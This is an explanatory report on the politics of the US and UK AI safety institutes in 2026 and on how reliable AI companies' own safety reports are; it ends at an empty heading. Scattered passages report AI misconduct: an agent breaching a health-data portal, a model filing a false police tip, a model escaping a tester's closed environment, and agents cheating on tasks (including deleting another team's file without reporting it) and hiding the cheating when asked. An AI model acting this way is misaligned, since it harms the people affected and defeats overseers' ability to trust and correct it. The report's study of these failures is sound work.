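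Most of the evidence comes from the United States. Between April and November 2026, CAISI lost two directors, largely stopped publishing its assessments of models, and came under closer White House control. Officials explained little of this in public, so outsiders often can't tell deliberate interference from disorganisation.

### A director removed after four days

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost his post as CAISI's director after four days. According to Transformer, the White House removed him, and people attributed the move partly to its dislike of Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk".

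Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported a milder case at the Commerce Department. While Burns was still going through onboarding, the department instead chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

The department's only explanation for the change was that it had decided to move in a different direction. It could reasonably have cited a conflict of interest, since a director fresh from Anthropic would have had to judge his former colleagues' models. But CAISI kept Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, as its head of AI safety. If the real motive was hostility to Anthropic, the removal showed other experts that they could lose a government job for having worked at an out-of-favour company. That would make it harder for CAISI to hire, because so many people with the right skills have worked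 for one of these companies.

At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to manage CAISI with him: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The invitation became public only in October, when a senior Commerce official described it to The Information, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). If that account is right, the head of CAISI's own department had already offered the White House a share of control, so the White House did not simply seize it later in the year.

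In May, the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation. Two sources told Transformer that CAISI was still testing models, so the deletion seems to have affected only what the public could read. But the government had never published the agreements, so outsiders had little other information about them.

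### What Executive Order 14409 set up

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that created a separate system for testing frontier models and did not mention CAISI. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) deals almost entirely with cybersecurity. It gave officials 60 days to create classified benchmarks and a voluntary framework for working with developers.

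The benchmarks measure how well a model can hack. A model that reaches a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", but the order leaves officials to decide where the threshold lies. Under the framework, a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
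- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

The order's 30-day period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, though some news reports described it as a period before public release. The order sets 30 days as a maximum and gives no minimum, so a company could offer three days and still comply. Even the full 30 days would leave little time for evaluations as deep as UK AISI's most careful ones.

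The order gives most of the work to the security agencies and the Treasury:

| Task | Who leads or decides | Role of NIST, CAISI's parent body |
|---|---|---|
| Design the classified benchmarks and set the threshold | Treasury, National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Consulted |
| Decide whether a particular model is covered | Director of the NSA | Not on the list of those to consult |
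| Design the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA, CISA | Consulted |
| Run a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Treasury, with the National Cyber Director, NSA and CISA | None stated |

There is a good case for giving the NSA a leading role, since it knows far more about hacking than a standards body does and can use secret intelligence about real attackers. But it also has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. Mitchell cited a report that the NSA was already using Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April, while the Pentagon was in open dispute with the company. An agency that wants early access to powerful models may not be the best judge of whether a company should release them.

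The order also sets up no tests for biological weapons, chemical weapons or loss of control. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the voluntary system could miss important models if major developers decline to take part or officials define "covered" too narrowly. The order relies on existing budgets. By gathering sensitive details about many companies' models, federal agencies could also become a more attractive target for spies and criminals.

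### The halt on publication

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the government put the executive order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the details. The instruction came amid concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The Journal expected CAISI to go on testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

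The report appeared on the day Anthropic released Fable 5. Three days later the government forced Fable and Mythos offline, and the public had no CAISI assessment to help them judge the decision.

If the official reason for the halt concerned only the transition to the new system, it should no longer apply, because the administration finalised the framework in early August. But ABC News reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. That is slightly too broad, because CAISI still publishes guidance on methods, though very few of its results. For example, NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a CAISI draft about how to measure the extra help people get from a model.

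### From Fall's resignation to the White House

Fall resigned on 20 July after three months in the job. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. That is hard to reconcile with the department's April statement, which, as Mitchell quoted it, announced Fall as CAISI's "next Director" and mentioned no time limit. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, later wrote that public reporting described Fall's departure as another White House removal. The available evidence doesn't show which account is right.

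Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director on 30 June, took over as acting head of CAISI. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but CAISI still had none on 8 November, almost 16 weeks later. An acting head who also runs all of NIST has less time for CAISI and probably less standing to resist an instruction from the White House.

A White House official said the voluntary testing framework was ready by 3 August, but did not explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The next day, the administration went through the framework with a group of companies. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, and that the executive order did not require publication.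 Companies that were not invited therefore could not see rules that might later apply to them.

It is unclear how final the document was. Forlini (2026) wrote in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others had reviewed a "current draft" at the meeting. The White House had still not published a framework by 10 September, when CBS News checked. Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that federal agencies by then faced a lawsuit amid allegations that the framework could hide corruption.

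Keeping the rules secret is much harder to justify than keeping a dangerous test result secret. Londoño, a writer at the libertarian Cato Institute, accepts in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (2026) that officials should withhold anything that would help an attacker. But a definition of "covered model" wouldn't help anyone attack anything. Londoño adds that secrecy invites suspicion whatever the government decides, since people may see an approval as a favour to a friendly company or a block as a punishment. Without published criteria, the government couldn't prove that it had judged every model fairly, even if it had.

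In October the government's AI work moved closer to the president. Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force that would consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). On 12 October Reuters relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press, in a story published by ABC News, that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. These last two reports may describe the same arrangement.

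The word "informally" is worrying because a White House official who suggests changing a report by phone may leave no record. A formal order from a minister or secretary would leave a document that a court or legislature could demand. Critics told the Associated Press that CAISI's findings could be "altered or muted" to suit the technology industry. So far this is a fear about what the arrangement allows, and nobody has produced a CAISI finding that the White House altered.

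### Does CAISI judge American and Chinese models alike?

Despite the halt on publication, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint preliminary assessment in July of Kimi K3, a powerful open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out cyberattacks. Officials have not explained why this assessment was allowed. The halt may have covered only unreleased or American models, or the administration may have made an exception because the British institute could have published the results on its own.

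Whatever the reason, after June the public could read a government finding about a Chinese model's weak safeguards but no new CAISI reports on the American models that most Americans use. American models also had problems that summer, but UK AISI and Anthropic, not CAISI, told the public about Mythos 5's conduct in the July hacking test.

CAISI's official aims make this imbalance look worse. The Department of Commerce says the centre must guard against foreign regulation of American technology and help "ensure US dominance of international AI standards". A report criticising an American model is awkward for both aims, while criticism of a Chinese one helps with them.

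There is less reason to doubt the tests themselves. CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) compared three Chinese models with four American ones on the same benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Favourable scoring could hardly produce a gap that wide. UK AISI, which has less interest in promoting American models, also endorsed the similar finding about Kimi K3.

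Even so, the two countries' models are hard to compare fairly. The leading American models are closed, so their developers can add filters and keep improving them after release. Anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model and run it without filters. A test that finds the Chinese model less well protected measures a real difference, but some of that difference comes from publishing the weights, which would also make an American model less well protected.

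Tests of ability could err in the other direction. American developers can help CAISI get the best out of their models, but Chinese developers generally don't, so CAISI might underestimate what Chinese models can do. Its political superiors would be happy to hear that American models were well ahead, so they would have little reason to ask CAISI to check the result.

CAISI has also varied how it presents its results. In 2024 its predecessor found that most public jailbreaks worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and gave the report the neutral title "Pre-Deployment Evaluation". The 2025 report put DeepSeek's "shortcomings and risks" in its title, and Lutnick used its release to declare that American AI dominated. The two reports came out under different administrations, so the change in tone may have had little to do with where the models were made. In May 2026 CAISI returned to a plain title, *CAISI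 Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*.

In its AI Action Plan, the administration told CAISI to study Chinese models for propaganda and censorship and to publish the results "as appropriate". According to reports that Khanna cited, CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models left this subject out. The omission doesn't fit the idea that CAISI has become a marketing office for American AI, because such results would have made American models look better. Officials may have had diplomatic reasons for leaving them out, or CAISI may have had too few staff for the work, but neither explanation has been publicly confirmed.

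The best way to remove the doubt would be to publish results for American and Chinese models side by side, from the same tests, with a foreign institute as co-author. CAISI and UK AISI have already published results for Kimi K3 together, so they would only need to do the same for a model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Britain's institute and its two governments

UK AISI depends on decisions in Washington as well as London. In September, the White House asked that American officials test new models first. Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge broke the news, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan. Washington dropped the request within three weeks, The Straits Times reported.

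The request closely resembled the arrangement in Executive Order 14409, under which the US government sees a model first and helps decide which trusted partners see it next. In August, Axios could not establish whether foreign governments would count as trusted partners. The September request may have been the first public sign of the answer, but nobody outside can check because the framework is secret.

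The request came from the office led by Cairncross, who had also helped to stop CAISI from publishing in June. If the request had remained in force, the same official would have limited both of the main public sources of government test results on American models. A British report could still have appeared after a model's release, but too late to help anyone decide whether to use the model on its first day.

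The British government's dealings with AI companies are friendlier and create a different problem. It signed non-binding memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July, both concerning economic growth and the use of AI in public services. The OpenAI memorandum mentions possible uses in justice, defence and education, and also covers investment in data centres and closer work with UK AISI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology signed both memoranda, and the institute was part of that department at the time.

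These agreements make the state a customer and a promoter of the companies whose models it tests. Being a customer can help the tests. A ministry that plans to use a model in the courts has a strong reason to find out beforehand whether the model invents facts or leaks confidential files. It can also refuse to buy, which gives the institute's findings more weight.

Promotion is harder to combine with testing. Suppose a minister announces that a company will build a large data centre in a poor region, and a week later UK AISI finds a serious flaw in the company's new model. The minister has no commercial interest in the model, but a harsh report would now be embarrassing. The flaw might also strengthen the case for a law that the company opposes. The Business Secretary rejected compulsory tests for fear of losing foreign technology, which suggests that this kind of concern matters to ministers.

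There is no public evidence that a British minister has blocked or softened one of UK AISI's reports. In October the institute published a detailed and unflattering study of Mythos 5, although the government had an agreement with Anthropic. But like CAISI, UK AISI has no statutory protection, so a future minister could stop its publications as easily as the White House stopped CAISI's.

### The case for secrecy and for closeness to power

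The administration has a reasonable argument for some secrecy. If a report shows that one model is much better than others at finding software flaws, criminals learn which model to use. The most detailed reports can also reveal which attacks work. These risks have grown since 2024 because the models can now do much more damage.

But evaluators can usually withhold the dangerous part and publish the rest, as UK AISI did in 2024. Kimi K3 also weakens the case for a general ban. Its weights are public, so nobody can withdraw it or force users to install better safeguards. An attacker who reads that its safeguards are weak can download it the same day. If the two institutes could safely publish that finding, it's hard to see why CAISI could not publish a carefully edited report on a closed American model, especially after the developer had fixed the flaws.

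Closeness to the White House may also have benefits. CAISI had little influence on the June order against Mythos and Fable, but three officials working near the president's advisers might have more say next time. Some people told the Associated Press that the move could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Transformer relayed reports that CAISI would play a "crucial" role in the administration's voluntary standards, although the executive order doesn't name it.

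Britain's experience gives this argument some support. Jade Leung's two roles brought UK AISI closer to the Prime Minister, and the institute kept publishing. The White House's arrangement for CAISI is more troubling because it came after a halt to publication, while CAISI had no permanent director. The extra money had also not arrived by November.

If CAISI's officials do gain influence, outsiders will find it hard to tell how they use it. An expert might persuade the president to delay a dangerous model, or might give honest advice that officials ignore and then have no public report to point to when things go wrong. Publishing reports protects the advisers as well as the public, because it shows what the advisers knew and when they said it.

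### Objections from Congress

Members of both parties have objected to the way the administration treats CAISI. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI continue its work and publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd praised the NSA's expertise and agreed that foreign spies could steal or sabotage American technology. But he argued that the NSA and CAISI should work together, and that published findings help researchers and companies outside government.

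House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) published a sharper letter, which Khanna sent to Lutnick on 13 August. Khanna asked why the White House had removed both directors, why the website section had disappeared and why CAISI could not publish its assessments. He set a deadline of 1 September and also asked how the department would respond to Chinese models such as Kimi K3, which had escaped from an outside tester's closed environment and reached the open internet in August.

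Both men based much of their case on competition with China. Budd valued CAISI's reports because they steer American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models, and Khanna devoted most of his letter to Chinese models and propaganda. This argument may be the most likely to persuade the administration. But an administration could address much of it by publishing more reports on Chinese models, which would do little to inform the public about flaws in American ones.

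### Would a law protect CAISI?

Some members of Congress want to write CAISI into law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee approved in June, would give CAISI's existing work a legal basis. According to Transformer, the bill would also commission a study on moving CAISI out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or into its own agency within the department.

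The Great American AI Act, a larger draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would make the move directly. Most Democrats disliked a provision that would override state AI laws, and this left the draft with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI from Commerce to the Department of Energy, War or State, because a department whose job is to promote economic growth may not want to hear about risks. Energy has experience with national security and runs powerful supercomputers. But the Department of War is a major customer for AI, so it would have a conflict of interest too.

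The events of 2026 provide a way to judge what a basic law would achieve:

| Event in 2026 | Would a law that only defines CAISI's duties and budget have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Burns's removal | No, unless it also limited the reasons for dismissing a director |
| Deletion of the website section | No, unless it required CAISI to disclose its agreements |
| A separate testing system under the security agencies | Perhaps, if it gave CAISI the leading role |
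| The halt on publication | No, unless it required CAISI to publish |
| Months without a permanent director | No, unless it set a deadline for an appointment |
| Informal reporting to the White House | Perhaps, if it fixed who supervises CAISI |

A law of this kind would mostly protect CAISI from abolition, which was never the main threat. Transformer wrote that CAISI "isn't under threat" but "has been sidelined". The most useful addition would be a requirement that CAISI publish a summary of each evaluation within a fixed time. CAISI could put dangerous details in a classified annex and send it to the relevant committees in Congress. If officials withheld an entire report from the public, they would have to explain why to committee members who could read it.

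Any current bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

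## How far can companies' own safety reports be trusted?

Because CAISI publishes so few results, most of what the public knows about the safety of American models comes from the companies that build them. In the best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, companies overlooked serious mistakes for months and reported incidents late, and Anthropic omitted from a public report doubts that it had included in the private version. None of these cases proves that a company lied in a safety report. Still, a company's report deserves more trust when it describes problems with its own model than when it gives favorable results.

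### The argument for outside checks

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) compares AI with other products. Car buyers don't rely on the manufacturer's own opinion of crash safety, and drug companies can't certify their own drugs. For AI, the federation argues, safety claims still rest "entirely" on tests that companies run or on testers they choose. That is too strong, because UK AISI chooses its own tests and METR assessed DeepSeek's models without the company's involvement. But the argument for outside checks doesn't need such a strong claim. It has four premises:

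1. A company holds most of the evidence about its model.
2. It gains from a favourable report.
3. It chooses what to disclose.
4. Outsiders rarely catch it when it leaves something out.

If all four are true, a favourable report is weak evidence of safety, because a company with a dangerous model might publish much the same report. The report may still be true.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of new models have a serious hidden danger. Companies publish favourable reports on 95% of the safe models and, because they miss the danger or play it down, on 60% of the dangerous ones. After reading a favourable report, the chance that the model is dangerous is (0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.95), or about 14%, not much lower than the original 20%. If an outside tester passed 95% of the safe models but only 10% of the dangerous ones, a pass would lower the chance to under 3%. An unfavourable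 report from the company would raise the chance from 20% to 67%, since companies seldom publish one about a safe model.

Companies hold most of the evidence. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it had no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outsiders could not have tested this model without Anthropic's help. Brundage and colleagues say that publishing more documents would not be enough, because companies have good reason to keep some details confidential and many details take an expert to interpret. Outsiders are better placed to test a model once it is on sale, as Amazon's researchers were with Fable.

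Companies have an incentive to publish good news, because a favourable report helps them sell a model and argue against regulation. That incentive is limited, because a company may face lawsuits and stricter rules if a hidden danger later causes harm. Companies do sometimes publish bad news, such as Anthropic's higher estimate of the risk from misaligned models.

It is hardest to test whether outsiders catch what companies leave out of their safety reports, because nobody can count the omissions that outsiders missed. Companies disclosed many of the known failures themselves, which could mean that they are candid or that nobody else was able to find out.

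### Scores for transparency and kept promises

Companies' freedom to choose what they disclose is easier to study. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues described "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry, and two scoring projects measured it later that year.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) scored AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power and the effects of their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The researchers changed some of the questions and added companies, so the fall doesn't prove that the same companies became more secretive.

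*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines eight voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the Biden administration, on subjects including safety testing and security. The researchers turned the commitments into a detailed scoring guide and searched for public evidence that each company had kept them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

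A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company protects its weights. The company may still protect them, since it has good reason not to describe its defences to thieves. The scores therefore measure how many promises an outsider can confirm, which is probably fewer than the companies kept. A company could raise its score by letting a trusted outsider inspect its security and publish a short conclusion.

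### Two versions of Anthropic's August report

Outsiders can rarely compare what a company tells the public with what it writes in private. METR could do so for Anthropic's August report because Anthropic gave it a private version.

The report covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may develop dangerous abilities faster than it can test for them. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said publicly that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its products and internal systems. The company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast.

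*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic reported a speed-up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

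A factor of two matters because Anthropic uses it in its safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company reaches a threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the increase. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of this project, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

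On 5 November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it disputed how close those models had come to the company's early-warning threshold, and thought it plausible that they had already crossed it.

Anthropic's public statement matched its best guess but left out how uncertain that guess was. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, and nobody can measure the speed of research that precisely. A member of the public who read "not yet" could reasonably have assumed a comfortable margin. On 10 November, almost three months after the August report, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, so it did not concede that the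 August statement was wrong.

Readers can't fully check METR's side of the argument either. METR separately studied the speed-up, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised its finding as development at around twice the pace of a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Readers who distrust Anthropic's account must therefore trust METR's, and METR depends on Anthropic for access.

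### Error, emphasis and dishonesty

A company's safety report can mislead for three different reasons. The company may be dishonest, stating something it knows to be false or hiding a fact in order to deceive. It may make an honest error, believing something that is wrong. Or it may emphasize facts selectively, so that every sentence is true but the overall impression is wrong. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" best fits selective emphasis, and the company could have avoided the problem by publishing its estimate with the range of uncertainty.

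Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, contained what looks like an honest error. To support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low, the company cited a survey about how people used its model. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also had broader objections, including that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse. METR would probably have rejected the company's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone.

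METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion because its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 supported it, as did the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field. So an outside check can also strengthen a company's claim.

The counting mistake favoured Anthropic's conclusion. One such mistake is weak evidence about motive, but a long series of them would be stronger. If mistakes were as likely to hurt a company's case as to help it, five in a row would help it only about 3% of the time. Someone could look for this kind of bias by keeping a list of corrections to companies' reports.

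In a more serious mistake, the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on conversations with the company's contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web reported that there were 133 million of these conversations. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and that, after disclosing it, the company changed a past risk rating for the worse. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, which probably reduced the danger. But Anthropic published the February report while the filters were still off for contractors, and it could not warn readers because it did not yet know about the gap.

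An outsider who only read Anthropic's documents would probably have missed the error too. A tester who sent forbidden requests through every route into the models, including the contractors', would have had a much better chance of finding it. Outside reviews of paperwork therefore offer little protection against this kind of error.

Proving dishonesty requires evidence of what the company knew, such as a message in which managers agreed to hide a result. Outsiders seldom see such messages, so the lack of proven lies is only modest evidence that companies haven't lied. Employees do see them, which is one reason Bommasani and colleagues recommend clear protection for whistleblowers.

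### Incidents reported late

A safety report can also mislead when it comes out before the company has found or disclosed a recent incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

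In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was caught as spam, so it probably did no harm. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the case publicly in October in a report on unintended actions by its models.

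Each delay may include time before the company noticed the incident and time between noticing it and telling the people affected. The first reflects poor monitoring and the second a choice to wait. The dates of the incident and the notification don't show how long each part lasted, so neither delay proves concealment. UK AISI's security monitoring took three days to flag the July hacking incident, which suggests that a two-month delay is avoidable, although that test produced unusual network traffic and a single web form might not.

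Delays like these mean that any company's list of incidents may be incomplete. If incidents happened at a steady rate and took two to three months to come to light, a report covering the previous six months would miss between a third and a half of them. Two cases are far too few to show that such delays are typical, but a company could help readers by reporting when each incident happened, when staff noticed it, and when they told those affected.

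### What a common test adds

Even a complete and honest system card gives results for only one company's models, usually on tests that the company chose. On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which runs models from many developers on the same tests. Its 17 benchmarks cover subjects such as chemical weapons, flattery and cheating.

The cheating test measures how often an AI agent exploits a loophole instead of doing a task properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without filing a report. Gray Swan has tested 20 models so far, using 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeating each variant five times. The scores below come from Gray Swan's tracker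 and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
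| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. Five runs of each of 25 scenarios make 125 runs, so one case of cheating is 0.8%. Some scenarios must have had more runs, because 4.1% is not a whole number of cases out of 125, but the lowest scores still depend on very few cases. For scores near 60%, a different choice of 25 scenarios could easily move the result by up to ten percentage points, so Grok 4.7 might not be better than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The gap between those two and the leading models is much too large for the choice of scenarios to explain.

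Google DeepMind's three scores range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a developer's name is a poor guide to how its models behave.

A reader could not have compiled this table from separate system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published two weeks before the tracker, assesses whether biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities reach OpenAI's own "High" or "Critical" levels. Anthropic's risk report instead rates four kinds of threat on a scale that includes "very low" and "low". The same model could be both "High" on OpenAI's scale, which measures capability, and "low" on Anthropic's, which measures the risk of a catastrophe.

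Readers can still learn from the cards whether a model has reached its developer's thresholds, and sometimes whether it behaves better than the previous model on the same test. The cards are much less useful for comparing companies, even when both companies report a cheating rate. If one reports 3% on easy tasks and another 15% on tasks with no legitimate solution, the model with the higher rate may well be better behaved.

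In July 2026, UK AISI also tested five frontier models for cheating by giving them the same cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Asking a model what it did is therefore not a reliable check.

Common tests replace each company's choices with the tester's. Gray Swan decides what counts as cheating. It also keeps its scenarios private, as UK AISI did with most of its cyber challenges, so other researchers can't check them. Gray Swan is a security company and may want AI developers as customers, although it publishes a policy on its independence. A model that recognises the scenarios as tests might cheat less in them than in real work. Still, all the developers face the same questions, and none can drop a bad score.

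### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federation of American Scientists includes aircraft among the products that get independent testing, but aircraft makers do much of the checking themselves. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some of a manufacturer's own employees to approve parts of a design on the agency's behalf. Boeing used this arrangement for the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, false readings from a single sensor caused a flight-control system called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly.

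*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS, the plane's flight-control software. The pilot called the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not share it with the FAA. The report also cites a 2016 internal Boeing survey of employees authorised to act on the FAA's behalf, in which 39% of those who answered reported undue pressure.

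The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), an international panel, found that information about MCAS had reached separate groups at the FAA in fragments, which made it hard for anyone to see what the system could do. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing also admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion.

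Boeing's employees had both the knowledge to spot the danger and an employer that wanted the plane approved on time. Staff who test models inside AI companies are in a similar position, but the comparison fails in several ways:

- The FAA had the power to refuse approval and delegated part of its work to Boeing. UK AISI and CAISI never had that power, so outside control over AI companies is weaker than it was over Boeing.
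- Aviation had detailed safety requirements that an inspector could check. Evaluators of AI are still working out which tests predict real harm, so bringing in outsiders would not fix everything.
- A plane crash is impossible to miss, and public investigators examine the wreckage. If a criminal uses a model to plan an attack, nobody may ever learn that the model helped.
- An AI company can withdraw a closed model within hours, as Anthropic did with Mythos and Fable in June. But developers also update their models much more often than aircraft, so a safety finding goes out of date sooner.

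### The case for trusting companies' reports

The public knows about several of these failures because the companies disclosed them, which is the best argument in the companies' favour. Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have noticed the missing filters. The blogger thezvi says in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was at first sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic had revealed alarming facts "that it did not have to disclose", provided it was not silently leaving out the worst. Companies will learn to disclose less if critics treat every admission as a scandal.

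Some outside reviews have also been favourable. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) described the evidence as "generally clearly represented", though it said more analysis would help in some places. Another METR team, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under a contract that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part of the text. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions. This is a good sign, but readers would not normally hear of a review that a company had vetoed.

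A company's staff have better access than any outsider, including to records of how people use its models. Outside tests are most useful where staff have the wrong incentives or overlook the same problems, but they are a poor substitute for the company's own safety work.

Legal risk is another reason to believe what companies write. Anthropic has filed to sell shares, and a company that makes false statements to investors can face lawsuits and penalties. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for faster research, a clearer warning than it gave the public in August. Shortly afterwards, it said it had met the threshold. But the law deters false statements better than it deters selective emphasis. For example, a lawyer could defend "not yet by a factor of 2" by pointing to the company's central estimate, which was just below two.

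## How do outside evaluators check safety claims from inside a company?

Many claims in a company's safety report concern what happens inside the company, such as how staff use unreleased models, who can copy a model's weights, and whether anyone would notice an AI agent misbehaving. Evaluators who can only send prompts to a model cannot check these claims. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting small teams of outsiders in to investigate.

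Outside evaluators can check a company's safety claims through what Jacob Charnock and colleagues call an embedded assessment in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. The evaluators usually work in the company's offices and get roughly the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work. Charnock and colleagues want companies to adopt the practice now, so their paper is a more reliable guide to how it could work than to how well it will work.

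### What testing from outside misses

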